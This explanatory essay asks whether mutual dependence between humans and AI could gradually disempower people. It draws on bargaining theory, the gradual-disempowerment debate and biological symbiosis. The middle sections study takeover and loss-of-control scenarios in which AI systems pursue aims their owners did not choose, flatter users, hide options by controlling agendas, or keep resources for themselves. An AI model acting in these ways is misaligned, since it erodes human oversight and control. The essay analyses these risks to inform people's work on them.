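# Could dependence between humans and AI lead to gradual human disempowerment?

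## Dependence and bargaining power

People and AI systems now rely on each other. AI companies need human writing and feedback to train their systems, engineers to build and maintain them, customers to pay for them, and governments willing to let them operate. People hand AI a growing share of their work and decisions. Some researchers worry that this arrangement could end in gradual disempowerment, a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. In this scenario, human influence would shrink because AI no longer needed what humans supply.

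Mutual need often fails to protect both sides. In a town with one large factory, the factory and its workers need each other, but the factory can move abroad and most of the workers can't. Its output may grow every year while the workers' say over wages and hours declines. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) explains why. It treats power as a property of a relationship, not of a person, and A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. How badly each side would fare alone therefore matters more than the fact that they need each other.

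### Outside options and the surplus

A party's outside option is what it would have if the partnership ended. Its bargaining position is how much it can obtain from the partnership, given both sides' outside options and its own power to withhold or punish. The best-known rule for turning outside options into a division comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way, and set four conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. The two should not settle for a deal when another would leave both better off. The result should not depend on the units in which each measures satisfaction. Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result, and two parties in identical positions should do equally well. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the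 deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

When the parties can settle up in money, the rule becomes simple. Call the joint output Y, the human outside option h and the AI side's outside option a. (The AI side here means AI systems together with the firms and states that own and run them.) The surplus is what cooperation adds, Y − h − a. Two gains that must add up to a fixed surplus have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

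human share = h + (Y − h − a)/2

Suppose humans and the AI side produce 100 together, while humans alone could produce 40 and the AI side alone could produce 10. The surplus from working together is 50. If they split it equally, humans get 40 plus 25, or 65. If the AI side improves until it could produce 60 alone, there is no surplus left to split, and humans get 40. If people have also lost skills and could produce only 10 alone, they get 25. If people had lost those skills but the AI side had stayed at 10, humans would get 50.

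In those numbers, humans lose 25 because the AI side needs them less and 15 because they need AI more. Either change can happen without the other. A society could keep all its skills and still lose bargaining power as machines improve. It could also lose bargaining power because its skills decay, even if machines don't improve.

The example also shows that humans can gain more from AI while becoming poorer. When humans can make 40 alone and the AI side 60, cooperation adds nothing, so humans get 40 with or without it. Once their skills have decayed, they get 25 with AI and would get only 10 alone. They now gain 15 from the partnership but have less than the 40 they had before. Evidence that people benefit more from AI each year would therefore be consistent with their position weakening as well as strengthening.

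Growth does not necessarily protect humans either. If joint output rises from 100 to 120 while the AI side's outside option rises from 10 to 60, the amount humans receive falls from 65 to 50. If output instead doubles to 200, humans receive 90, but their share of the total still falls from 65 to 45 percent. Someone who cares about living standards may find that acceptable, but the percentage matters more to someone who cares about influence.

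### How much weight the numbers can bear

The equal split is an assumption, and a rival model gives different answers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes parties who take turns making offers and lose something with every delay. In this model, a threat to leave for something worse than the expected deal is not credible, so an outside option affects the outcome only if it is better than that deal. When both sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, each gets half of the whole output, unless one side could make more than half alone. That side then gets what it could make alone, and the other gets the rest.

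The table shows what humans would get from a joint output of 100 under Nash's equal split, alternating offers, and a lopsided version of Nash's rule that gives them a tenth of the surplus.

| Humans alone | AI side alone | Equal split of surplus | Alternating offers | Humans get a tenth of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 65 | 50 | 45 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 13 |
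| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 18 |

Humans don't gain from either change in any column, but the size of their loss varies a lot. Losing human skills lowers the human payoff by 15 under the equal split, by nothing under alternating offers, and by 27 when humans receive only a tenth of the surplus. Under alternating offers, the AI side's growing independence doesn't affect the human payoff until the AI side could make more than 50 alone. Each further unit then lowers the human payoff by a full unit, compared with half a unit under the equal split, so the decline would come with little warning. Binmore and colleagues add that the model is sensitive to when a party can leave, because several different outcomes become possible if it can do so straight after the other side rejects its offer.

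The figure of a tenth comes from labour economics. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studied four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. Better benefits improve a worker's outside option, so Nash's rule predicts higher pay. The economists set the workers' share of the surplus at about 10 percent, based on earlier studies of how much of a firm's gains go to its workers' wages. With that share, the rule predicted that wages would rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. They rose by less than one cent, and the data ruled out a rise of more than three.

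That result counts against the simplest use of the rule, but it does not make outside options irrelevant. Jäger and colleagues point to models in which the alternative that moves wages is a competing job offer rather than unemployment, and to alternating-offer models in which the threat is to prolong the bargaining. An Austrian worker's benefit is also a much smaller outside option than a whole society's ability to feed and govern itself without AI. Still, the example is best read for the direction of its effects, and the 65 and the 25 are not forecasts.

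### Law, force and the off switch

Nash's first version of the theory assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent. This assumption rules out theft, conquest and switching a machine off. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. When threats are possible, the parties' outside options no longer depend only on who can produce what.

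Suppose the AI side could make 60 alone, but the law lets humans shut its systems down if talks fail, leaving it with 10. The equal-split rule then puts humans back at 65, even though the technology hasn't changed. Ownership can instead weaken humans' position. If humans could make 40 alone only by using land, power stations and machines that now belong to AI companies, their real outside option is lower than 40. Bargaining power can therefore depend as much on courts, police and property registers as on anyone's skill.

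An off switch gives humans bargaining power only if the other side believes someone would use it. A society that could produce 40 units of output without AI can threaten a shutdown fairly calmly. If it could produce only 10, a shutdown would ruin it, so the threat would be less credible. Dependence on AI can therefore weaken human control even when the legal power to shut AI down is intact.

A similar difficulty is that the bargain may not last. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) places Nash's rule among cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. If humans secured 65 today and the AI side's outside option later rose to 60, the AI side could use its stronger position to renegotiate unless something held it to the bargain.

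The example also treats humanity as one negotiator, which it isn't. A company that needs human writing can turn to other writers if one refuses its terms, so each writer has very little bargaining power, even if all of them together have a great deal. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's theory to groups that have their own outside options, which limit the deals that can hold. Applied to AI, this allows for a group of humans who do better by joining the AI side than by staying with everyone else.

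Emerson described four ways to even out an unequal relationship. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger provides, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party want more from it, or organise into a coalition that cuts off the stronger party's alternatives. He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less. This reduces tension but may leave the imbalance in place. People who had come to feel comfortable with AI making their decisions might report no loss.

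### AI systems and the people who own them

"The AI side" can mean either AI systems themselves or the people who control them. When a company's AI does work that people used to do, the company collects the revenue. If that remains the case, humans as a species would still be in charge, but a fall in the human share from 65 to 25 would be a transfer from most people to a smaller group of shareholders, executives or officials.

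In the other case, the owners lose control too. They may be unable to direct their systems, or any firm or government that overrules its AI may fall behind those that don't. Influence would then pass to the systems themselves. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because it shows only that 75 went to the AI side. Distinguishing them requires evidence about ownership, taxes and elections for the first case, and for the second, evidence about whether AI systems pursue aims their owners did not choose and whether the owners can still stop them.

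Emerson's question of "over whom" an actor has power is useful here because power need not follow a single hierarchy. An AI company can dominate its users while depending on a state for electricity and permits, and that state may in turn rely on the company to run its tax office or its army.

### Why biology comes into it

Humans have no earlier partnership with AI to look back on, but biology has many partnerships between unlike organisms. Some are hundreds of millions of years old, and the terms of many partnerships changed over time. Souza, Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues (2024) note in *Modeling endosymbioses* that even closely integrated organisms sometimes abandon or replace their partners.

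Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between different species, whether it helps or harms either one. The host is the larger partner, and the symbiont is the smaller one that lives in or on it. In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside the cells or body of another. Mutualism is a relationship in which both species gain. Obligate dependence means that a partner cannot survive or reproduce without the other, while an association is facultative when the partner can. Humans resemble the host in some comparisons with AI and the symbiont in others.

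Dependence and benefit are different things in biology too. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, mention host "addiction", in which a host comes to need a symbiont that has not improved it. Biologists can measure something like the host's outside option by removing the symbiont and seeing how the host copes. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, gathered such experiments for 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Losing a symbiont that passes from parent to offspring cut the host's fitness (its growth, survival or reproduction) by 52 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for symbionts that hosts pick up from their surroundings. This is a correlation, and the figures cover only the host's dependence on the symbiont.

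The more dependent partner can still have some control over the other. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, tested five pairings of a single-celled animal-like host with the algae inside it. In two of them, only the algae could live alone, yet the host still regulated how many algae it carried.

Some biologists have applied the bargaining models to partnerships between species. Akçay and Roughgarden, in *Negotiation of Mutualism*, modelled the trade between a legume and the bacteria in its root nodules, which supply it with nitrogen, as a negotiation. Clark and colleagues, in *Unfair trade underground revealed by integrating data with Nash bargaining models*, fitted Nash's rule to measurements from one such partnership. Equal bargaining power did not match the data, because the plant's growth carried more weight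 than the bacteria's. The plant's bargaining power also rose as soil nitrogen fell, which is when one would expect the plant to need its bacteria most. A worse outside option can evidently accompany more bargaining power of another kind, a possibility the equal-split example leaves out.

Natural selection and body chemistry, rather than negotiation, set the terms between plants and bacteria, usually over many generations, whereas a company can retrain or replace an AI system within months and a parliament can change the rules even faster. The analogy can suggest mechanisms to look for, but it proves nothing about AI. Souza and colleagues make the related point that when a mathematical model built for one biological partnership fails on another, the failure can reveal a real difference between the two. People, unlike bacteria, can at least in principle foresee where a partnership is heading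 and organise to change its terms.

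## The argument that humans could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control slowly, as companies, governments and individuals keep choosing whichever option is cheaper or better, which is increasingly AI rather than a person. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people or wanting power. In most older accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, a very capable system outwits people and seizes control within a short time.

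### The premises

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so a company or government that ruined its people would ruin itself. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit makes it the core of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), where he argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it.

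Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. AI could eventually do that work too, and could also make decisions, produce art and keep people company.

AI that can substitute for people threatens their influence because competition pushes institutions to use it. Suppose one investment fund requires a committee of people to approve every trade, while a rival lets its AI trade immediately. If the AI is good enough, the rival earns more and attracts the first fund's clients. Even if everyone on the committee believes people should stay in charge, the fund will have to drop the committee or shrink. Ministries and armies face similar pressure if their rivals decide faster. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

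People normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters back laws that restrain companies or newspapers embarrass ministers. The paper's next claim is that these corrections could fail together. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules, which then raise their profits further. A state that doesn't rely on taxing its people's work has less reason to object. Culture could also shift, because ideas that stopped a group from working or raising children have tended to die out with the group, and that check weakens if machines make and spread much of what people read and watch.

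The last premise is that the loss may be permanent. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives three reasons to expect this. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every structure it had entered would be complex and expensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans have little influence and no realistic means of restoring it.

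The belief that AI can replace a lot of human work is now fairly common, and many critics of the argument share it. That belief alone doesn't imply that humans would lose influence, because a society could automate nearly all its work and still be run by and for people. The argument therefore also depends on its claims about competition, reinforcement and permanence.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions whether institutions are as well aligned with people today as Kulveit and colleagues assume, and points out that their framework needs enough alignment for mistakes to get corrected. If the criticism is right, AI is less to blame for human powerlessness, but a society that corrects its mistakes badly would also be worse at stopping a gradual loss of human influence.

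### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence but may live better than before. In the absolute case, they can no longer reliably get what they need. The earlier bargaining example included a relative loss in the case where joint output doubled.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described how the relative loss might become absolute. In his scenario, goods and services first get much cheaper, and people live in what he calls luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. This could last a long time. But once the machine economy has doubled enough times, something basic such as land or power becomes scarce, and people have to compete with machines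 for it. A family living on an acre of land might then look criminally wasteful, because the same sunlight and energy could run millions of digital minds.

People could become richer and still lose this competition. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while the human share of income falls from 65 percent to 1 percent. Human income then rises from 65 to 100, but if land has become ten times as expensive, people can buy less than a sixth as much of it as before.

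The usual answer is that a huge economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the resources humans need shrink as fast as AI's uses for resources grow. Humans need land, food and energy, and AI can use at least the land and energy. Neither side has shown which will change faster. Duvenaud himself told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. He thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position, which is a weaker claim than saying they would starve.

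### Misaligned AI, or power in a few hands

Another criticism accepts much of the argument but denies that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the argument depend on one of two more familiar problems. Either the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what the people it works for want, or a small group of humans ends up with power.

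Davidson argues that humans' collective share of wealth needn't fall even if people stop earning wages, because the income from machines will go to whoever owns them. Human owners could have AI invest on their behalf, so they wouldn't need to be clever to stay rich. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could run more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of computing, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Davidson acknowledges that all this points towards extreme inequality among humans.

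Davidson expects whoever has money to shape culture. AI might produce most books and videos, but humans would still decide which ones to pay for. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. As for the state, he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would lose power. They would have every reason to keep it, and AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose it. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

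This objection applies to the premise that those who resist lose out, because an owner who lets AI do everything can compete without giving up the profits. It also applies to the claim about reinforcement, because if humans keep their wealth, the links between the economy, culture and the state might preserve human influence in all of them. It doesn't affect the premise that AI can be a competitive substitute for humans.

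Kulveit replied that the disagreement depends partly on what "aligned" means. He thinks disempowerment can happen without misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that disempowerment requires misalignment if the word means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson still disagreed, answering that if AI met even the first, more modest standard, he would be much less worried about a gradual loss of influence than about AI that seeks power.

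On ownership, Kulveit replied that shares and tax revenues are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Access to ownership is also uneven. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But this restriction fits Davidson's view at least as well as Kulveit's, since the people who could invest would become richer and the AI systems would gain nothing from it.

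Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the British monarchy to show that formal ownership can outlast real control. The king once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. The tax office still bears his title, but he has almost no say in what it does. Duvenaud adds that English aristocrats owned the land and knew the right people, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that the kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way with those precedents in mind. The example shows that a title may eventually mean little, but it is poor evidence that the people who hold titles would give up their power without resisting.

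The ownership argument looks weakest on culture. Davidson treats consumers' tastes as a limit on what AI can produce, but Kulveit points out that culture forms those tastes. He cites anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing American debate and reach even Elon Musk. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole spiral, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, which is a bold claim to base on a work from 2014. Cultural influence could also stay balanced, because if engaging material becomes very cheap to make, a pro-human group with 1 percent of the funding might produce things that people enjoy as much as anything the other 99 percent pays for.

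Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they serve their users badly and keep most of what they produce for worthless projects of their own. People who depend on these systems come to believe this is fine, and companies stop selling AI that tells them otherwise. More cautious people use AI less, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale unlikely. He also doubts that middling alignment would last for years, since people could have millions of AI systems research how to improve it.

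One of Kulveit's co-authors argued in the same discussion that people could solve alignment and still not use the solution. If the safer system is slower or less capable, competition may push people towards the less safe one. Leaders may also accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Such leaders could agree to hold back, but they would have to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

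Part of this dispute is about what counts as losing influence. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment to include people forcing their will on others, and *Extreme Power Concentration* treats the gradual process as one route to rule by a few. Somebody who has lost a job and has no say in politics may not care much whether a shareholder or a machine makes the decisions. But the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent the outcome, because a shareholder can be taxed, sued or voted against as long as courts and elections still work.

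### Whether loyal AI would be enough

One objection is that if AI is as capable as the argument assumes, people could use it to defend themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AIs, each trained on one citizen's needs, ethics and political preferences, which debate and vote on their owners' behalf. Davidson suggests something similar for political oversight, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their remedies. Loyal AI could bargain for people who would otherwise be outclassed, and warn them while they still had time to act. The objection therefore challenges the argument's premises about competition and permanence.

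Davidson also denies that handing over decisions is always a loss. People are often selfish or incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this possibility by distinguishing control over AI from control over the things humanity cares about. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate gives up control of the operation but may gain control over how long she lives. The comparison is limited, though, because the patient can choose another surgeon next time, while humanity may not be able to replace an AI it has come to depend on.

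Kulveit asks in reply whose AI it would be. If a government's systems are loyal to the state as an institution, he expects officials to end up rubber-stamping what the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship. Davidson finds the first case puzzling, because officials could see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and because an AI that was really loyal to the state should pursue the state's stated purposes, which include protecting its citizens.

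Advice also helps only if people believe it. One respondent to Davidson asked why political leaders so regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. A personal AI that gives honest warnings may lose customers to one that flatters them. Companies and ministries would also have AI working for them, and could afford to run more of it than a single household could.

In the bargaining example, even a brilliant negotiator would have gained humans nothing once the two sides could make as much apart as together, because there was no surplus to divide. A representative is most useful when the other side still needs something. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models this formally, with the gains from trade with humans falling to zero as AI stops depending on them. In that model, arrangements that protect humans are secure only while AI's remaining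 need for people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share that humans require.

An AI that didn't need humans might leave them alone, but the paper argues that they would still lose out if it wanted resources they hold, however it felt about them. It concedes that laws could still protect people if those laws remained binding after humans lost their leverage. The model also assumes that AI has wants of its own. If AI remains a tool, other people are bargaining with its owner, and the argument is again about inequality between humans.

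### Whether people would push back

People would have a long time to notice a gradual loss of influence. Davidson thinks this is a reason to worry about it less than about a coup or a sudden takeover, both of which could be over before anyone could respond. People would understand the problem better as it developed and would have powerful AI to help with it. In the extreme case, every human would have an interest in solving it.

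Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* has plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows the process down. In his reading, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict, reversals and movements that nobody had planned for. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. That anticipation has at least begun, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) bringing gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October.

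Jedlička's criticism applies to the premises about reinforcement and permanence. It's somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society would weaken resistance in the others. But their explanation of how resistance could fail isn't evidence that it will, and Jedlička doesn't show that it will succeed. Conflict could end with stronger protections for people or with a government determined to prevent further protests.

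Duvenaud fears something like the latter. He expects voters to elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, and those politicians to find that foreign competition leaves them no workable way to do it. If 30 or 40 percent of adults have no job, they have time to block roads all day, and a state might restrict their freedom in order to survive. Wiblin noticed a tension here, because people with more time and AI assistance would seem to have more political power. Duvenaud agreed that their effectiveness would be what provoked the crackdown. He may be right about some governments, but this part of his story is no longer a quiet drift, because citizens would know what they were losing and who was taking it.

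Existing political rights offer another defence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control much of the economy, but argues that humans could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute income, for instance through tax credits or a universal basic income. That would limit how far economic losses spread into politics. This defence works only if votes still influence what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

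### Counting who can decide

Much of this debate would be easier to settle if influence were easier to measure. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the American policy research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring it with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that ability. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

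A company board with five seats and majority rule is a simple example. Any three directors can carry a vote, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible trios. The table shows how these trios change as AI systems take over seats from people.

| AI seats | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
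| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, humans can still pass a motion without any AI's support, but only if all three of them agree. With a third AI seat, they no longer can, and the AI directors can pass motions without a human. The number of possible groups of three humans who could pass a motion falls most when the first AI joins, at which point nobody on the board would say that humans had lost control. The smallest coalition that can pass a motion always has three members, so an auditor who looked only at its size would find no change.

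Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which human agency can erode. One, shown in the table, is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of decision-making. If two of five human directors leave and nobody replaces them, two votes are enough to carry a motion. Every minimal coalition still consists of humans, but fewer people have a say.

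AI control of the agenda is harder to see. Suppose all five directors are human, and an AI reads forty proposals and passes four of them to the board. Any three directors form a majority, but no majority can approve the other thirty-six proposals. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle pathway, because the directors may never learn that the missing options existed. Counting only the directors' votes would miss the AI's influence, so the count would have to include the AI as a gatekeeper whose consent every proposal needs.

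In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is not quite the same as rule by AI. Three human generals who decide everything by unanimous agreement would meet the definition, while a board of five AI directors deciding by majority vote would not, because any of ten trios could carry a vote, even though humans would have no seat. The membership of the coalitions therefore matters as much as their number, and can help distinguish Davidson's concentration of power from a loss of influence by all humans.

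However, knowing which directors are AIs doesn't tell us whose wishes they follow. Three AI directors might follow the instructions of three human shareholders who dislike each other. The three may then never vote together, and human wishes would still decide the result. Alternatively, the three might share a supplier and vote alike on everything. The table is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the argument about alignment.

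The model also doesn't show how likely boards or countries are to move down the table, or how fast. Estimating that would take evidence about actual decisions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI's authority covers. Without such records, forecasts rest largely on personal judgement. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but that figure includes dangers other than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when an alignment failure or a much faster takeover occurs.

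## Mitochondria and chloroplasts: genes moved to the host

Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will lose influence once AI stops needing them. Mitochondria and chloroplasts show that a partner can lose its independence even while its host still needs it.

Mitochondria release energy from food in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Chloroplasts capture energy from sunlight in plants and algae. Both are organelles, compartments that do a particular job inside a cell. They descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside larger cells more than a billion years ago. The chloroplast's ancestor was a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that photosynthesises. Biologists call chloroplasts and their colourless relatives plastids.

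A free-living bacterium needs genes for everything it does. Most genes are stretches of DNA with the instructions for one protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Nobody can count the genes of the ancient bacteria that became mitochondria and chloroplasts, but their living relatives give a rough idea. One relative of the mitochondrion's ancestor has genes for more than 6,700 proteins, according to *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom*. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, only 13 of which encode proteins. *Understanding protein import in diverse non-green plastids* reports that living cyanobacteria, which are relatives of the chloroplast's ancestor, have 3,000 to 7,500 genes, while the chloroplasts of land plants have about 90 that encode proteins.

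The organelles remained complex, though. Kelly (2021) notes in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* that human mitochondria and plant chloroplasts each contain more than 1,000 different proteins. The cell makes nearly all of these proteins from genes in its nucleus, the compartment that holds the host's own DNA, and then moves them into the organelles.

Some of those genes came from the bacteria through endosymbiotic gene transfer, the movement of genes from a symbiont's genome into the host's nucleus. Others already belonged to the host or came from unrelated bacteria. Many of the symbionts' original genes disappeared. Transferred genes did not always keep their original function. About 800 human genes seem to descend from the mitochondrion's ancestor, but *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA* reports that only about 200 of them encode proteins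 found in mitochondria.

### How a gene moves

The DNA first has to get out of the organelle. *Plastid genes in motion* (Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung, 2026), a review of the process in plants, describes two ways this can happen. Heat can make plastids burst, and pollen grains break down their plastids as they mature. Both release DNA into the cell, and some of it reaches the nucleus.

A fragment then has to join a chromosome. This can happen when both strands of the nuclear DNA break, because the cell sometimes inserts a fragment into the gap while repairing it. Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, disabled one or the other of the two main repair pathways in tobacco plants. In pollen, chloroplast DNA then joined the nuclear genome 5 to 20 times as often, probably because breaks stayed open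 longer. In leaf tissue, about as much DNA seemed to reach the nucleus as before, but more of it stayed. Fast repair therefore limits the transfer, although the plant probably needs at least one of the pathways to join the fragment at all.

Most DNA fragments that reach the nucleus do nothing. A bacterial gene lacks a nuclear promoter, the stretch of DNA where the host's machinery starts reading, and the cell may also silence the gene with chemical tags. If the gene lands beside a suitable promoter, the cell can make its protein, but outside the organelle. To enter the organelle, the protein needs a transit peptide, a short extra sequence that works like an address label. Protein complexes in the organelle's membranes recognise the label and pull the protein through. Without this process, called protein import, the organelle could not use proteins from nuclear genes.

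Once the nuclear copy works, the cell has two sources of the same protein. A mutation that ruins the organelle's copy then does no harm, so natural selection stops removing such mutations and the copy decays. The nuclear copy is then essential, and the replacement is irreversible. Zhong and colleagues describe a gene partway through this decay, the chloroplast gene *rps16* in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. A nuclear gene has taken over its job. The chloroplast still copies *rps16* into RNA, the usual step before making a protein, but the gene no longer works.

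The organelle's copy of a gene decays only after the replacement is working, so the cell can lose the option of going back without the organelle performing worse at any stage.

### Measuring the transfer rate

Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis (2003), in *Direct measurement of the transfer rate of chloroplast DNA into the nucleus*, observed the early steps of gene transfer as they happened. They inserted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin into the chloroplasts of tobacco plants, and designed it to work only in the nucleus. They fertilised ordinary tobacco with pollen from these plants and screened about 250,000 offspring for resistance. Sixteen seedlings of independent origin were resistant, and they passed on the resistance as plants pass on nuclear genes. This is a rate of about one transfer for every 16,000 pollen grains.

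The rate is high enough to matter over evolutionary time, but it measures how often DNA reaches the nucleus, not how often a chloroplast gene relocates successfully. The resistance gene already had a nuclear promoter, and its protein did not need to return to the chloroplast. An ordinary chloroplast gene would usually have stayed silent. But the experiment missed every fragment that didn't include the resistance gene, so the total rate of DNA transfer must be higher.

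Many transferred genes are also later lost. Sheppard and Timmis (2009) studied nine tobacco lines that passed on the resistance less often than expected, and found that the plants had been deleting the gene (*Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*). Transfer is much rarer in cells other than pollen, at about one in five million, according to *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution*.

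### Why the traffic runs one way

*Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* notes that DNA moves from organelles to the nucleus considerably more often than it moves back. This is partly because a leaf cell may have 100 chloroplasts but has only one nucleus. The cell can survive if a chloroplast bursts and spills its DNA, but it would die if the nucleus burst.

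If this is right, cells with a single chloroplast should transfer few genes, because the accident that frees the DNA also kills the cell. *Parallel evolution of highly conserved plastid genome architecture* calls this the "limited transfer window hypothesis". Its proposers based it on a comparison of land plants, which have many chloroplasts per cell and a higher transfer rate, with the alga *Chlamydomonas*, which has one chloroplast per cell.

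Mitochondria can also take in DNA. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Involving Chloroplasts* reports that the mitochondria of most seed plants examined contain sequences from both the nucleus and the plastids, though plastids seem to resist foreign DNA. But these sequences need not be working genes. In *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024) mention only rare cases of mitochondria gaining genes, such as a repair gene in certain corals that probably arrived with a virus.

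Natural selection may also favour moving genes to the nucleus. Organelles often reproduce without mixing their DNA with DNA from other lineages, so harmful mutations are hard to remove and can build up over generations, a process called Muller's ratchet. Sexual reproduction mixes nuclear genes, so some offspring can inherit undamaged versions.

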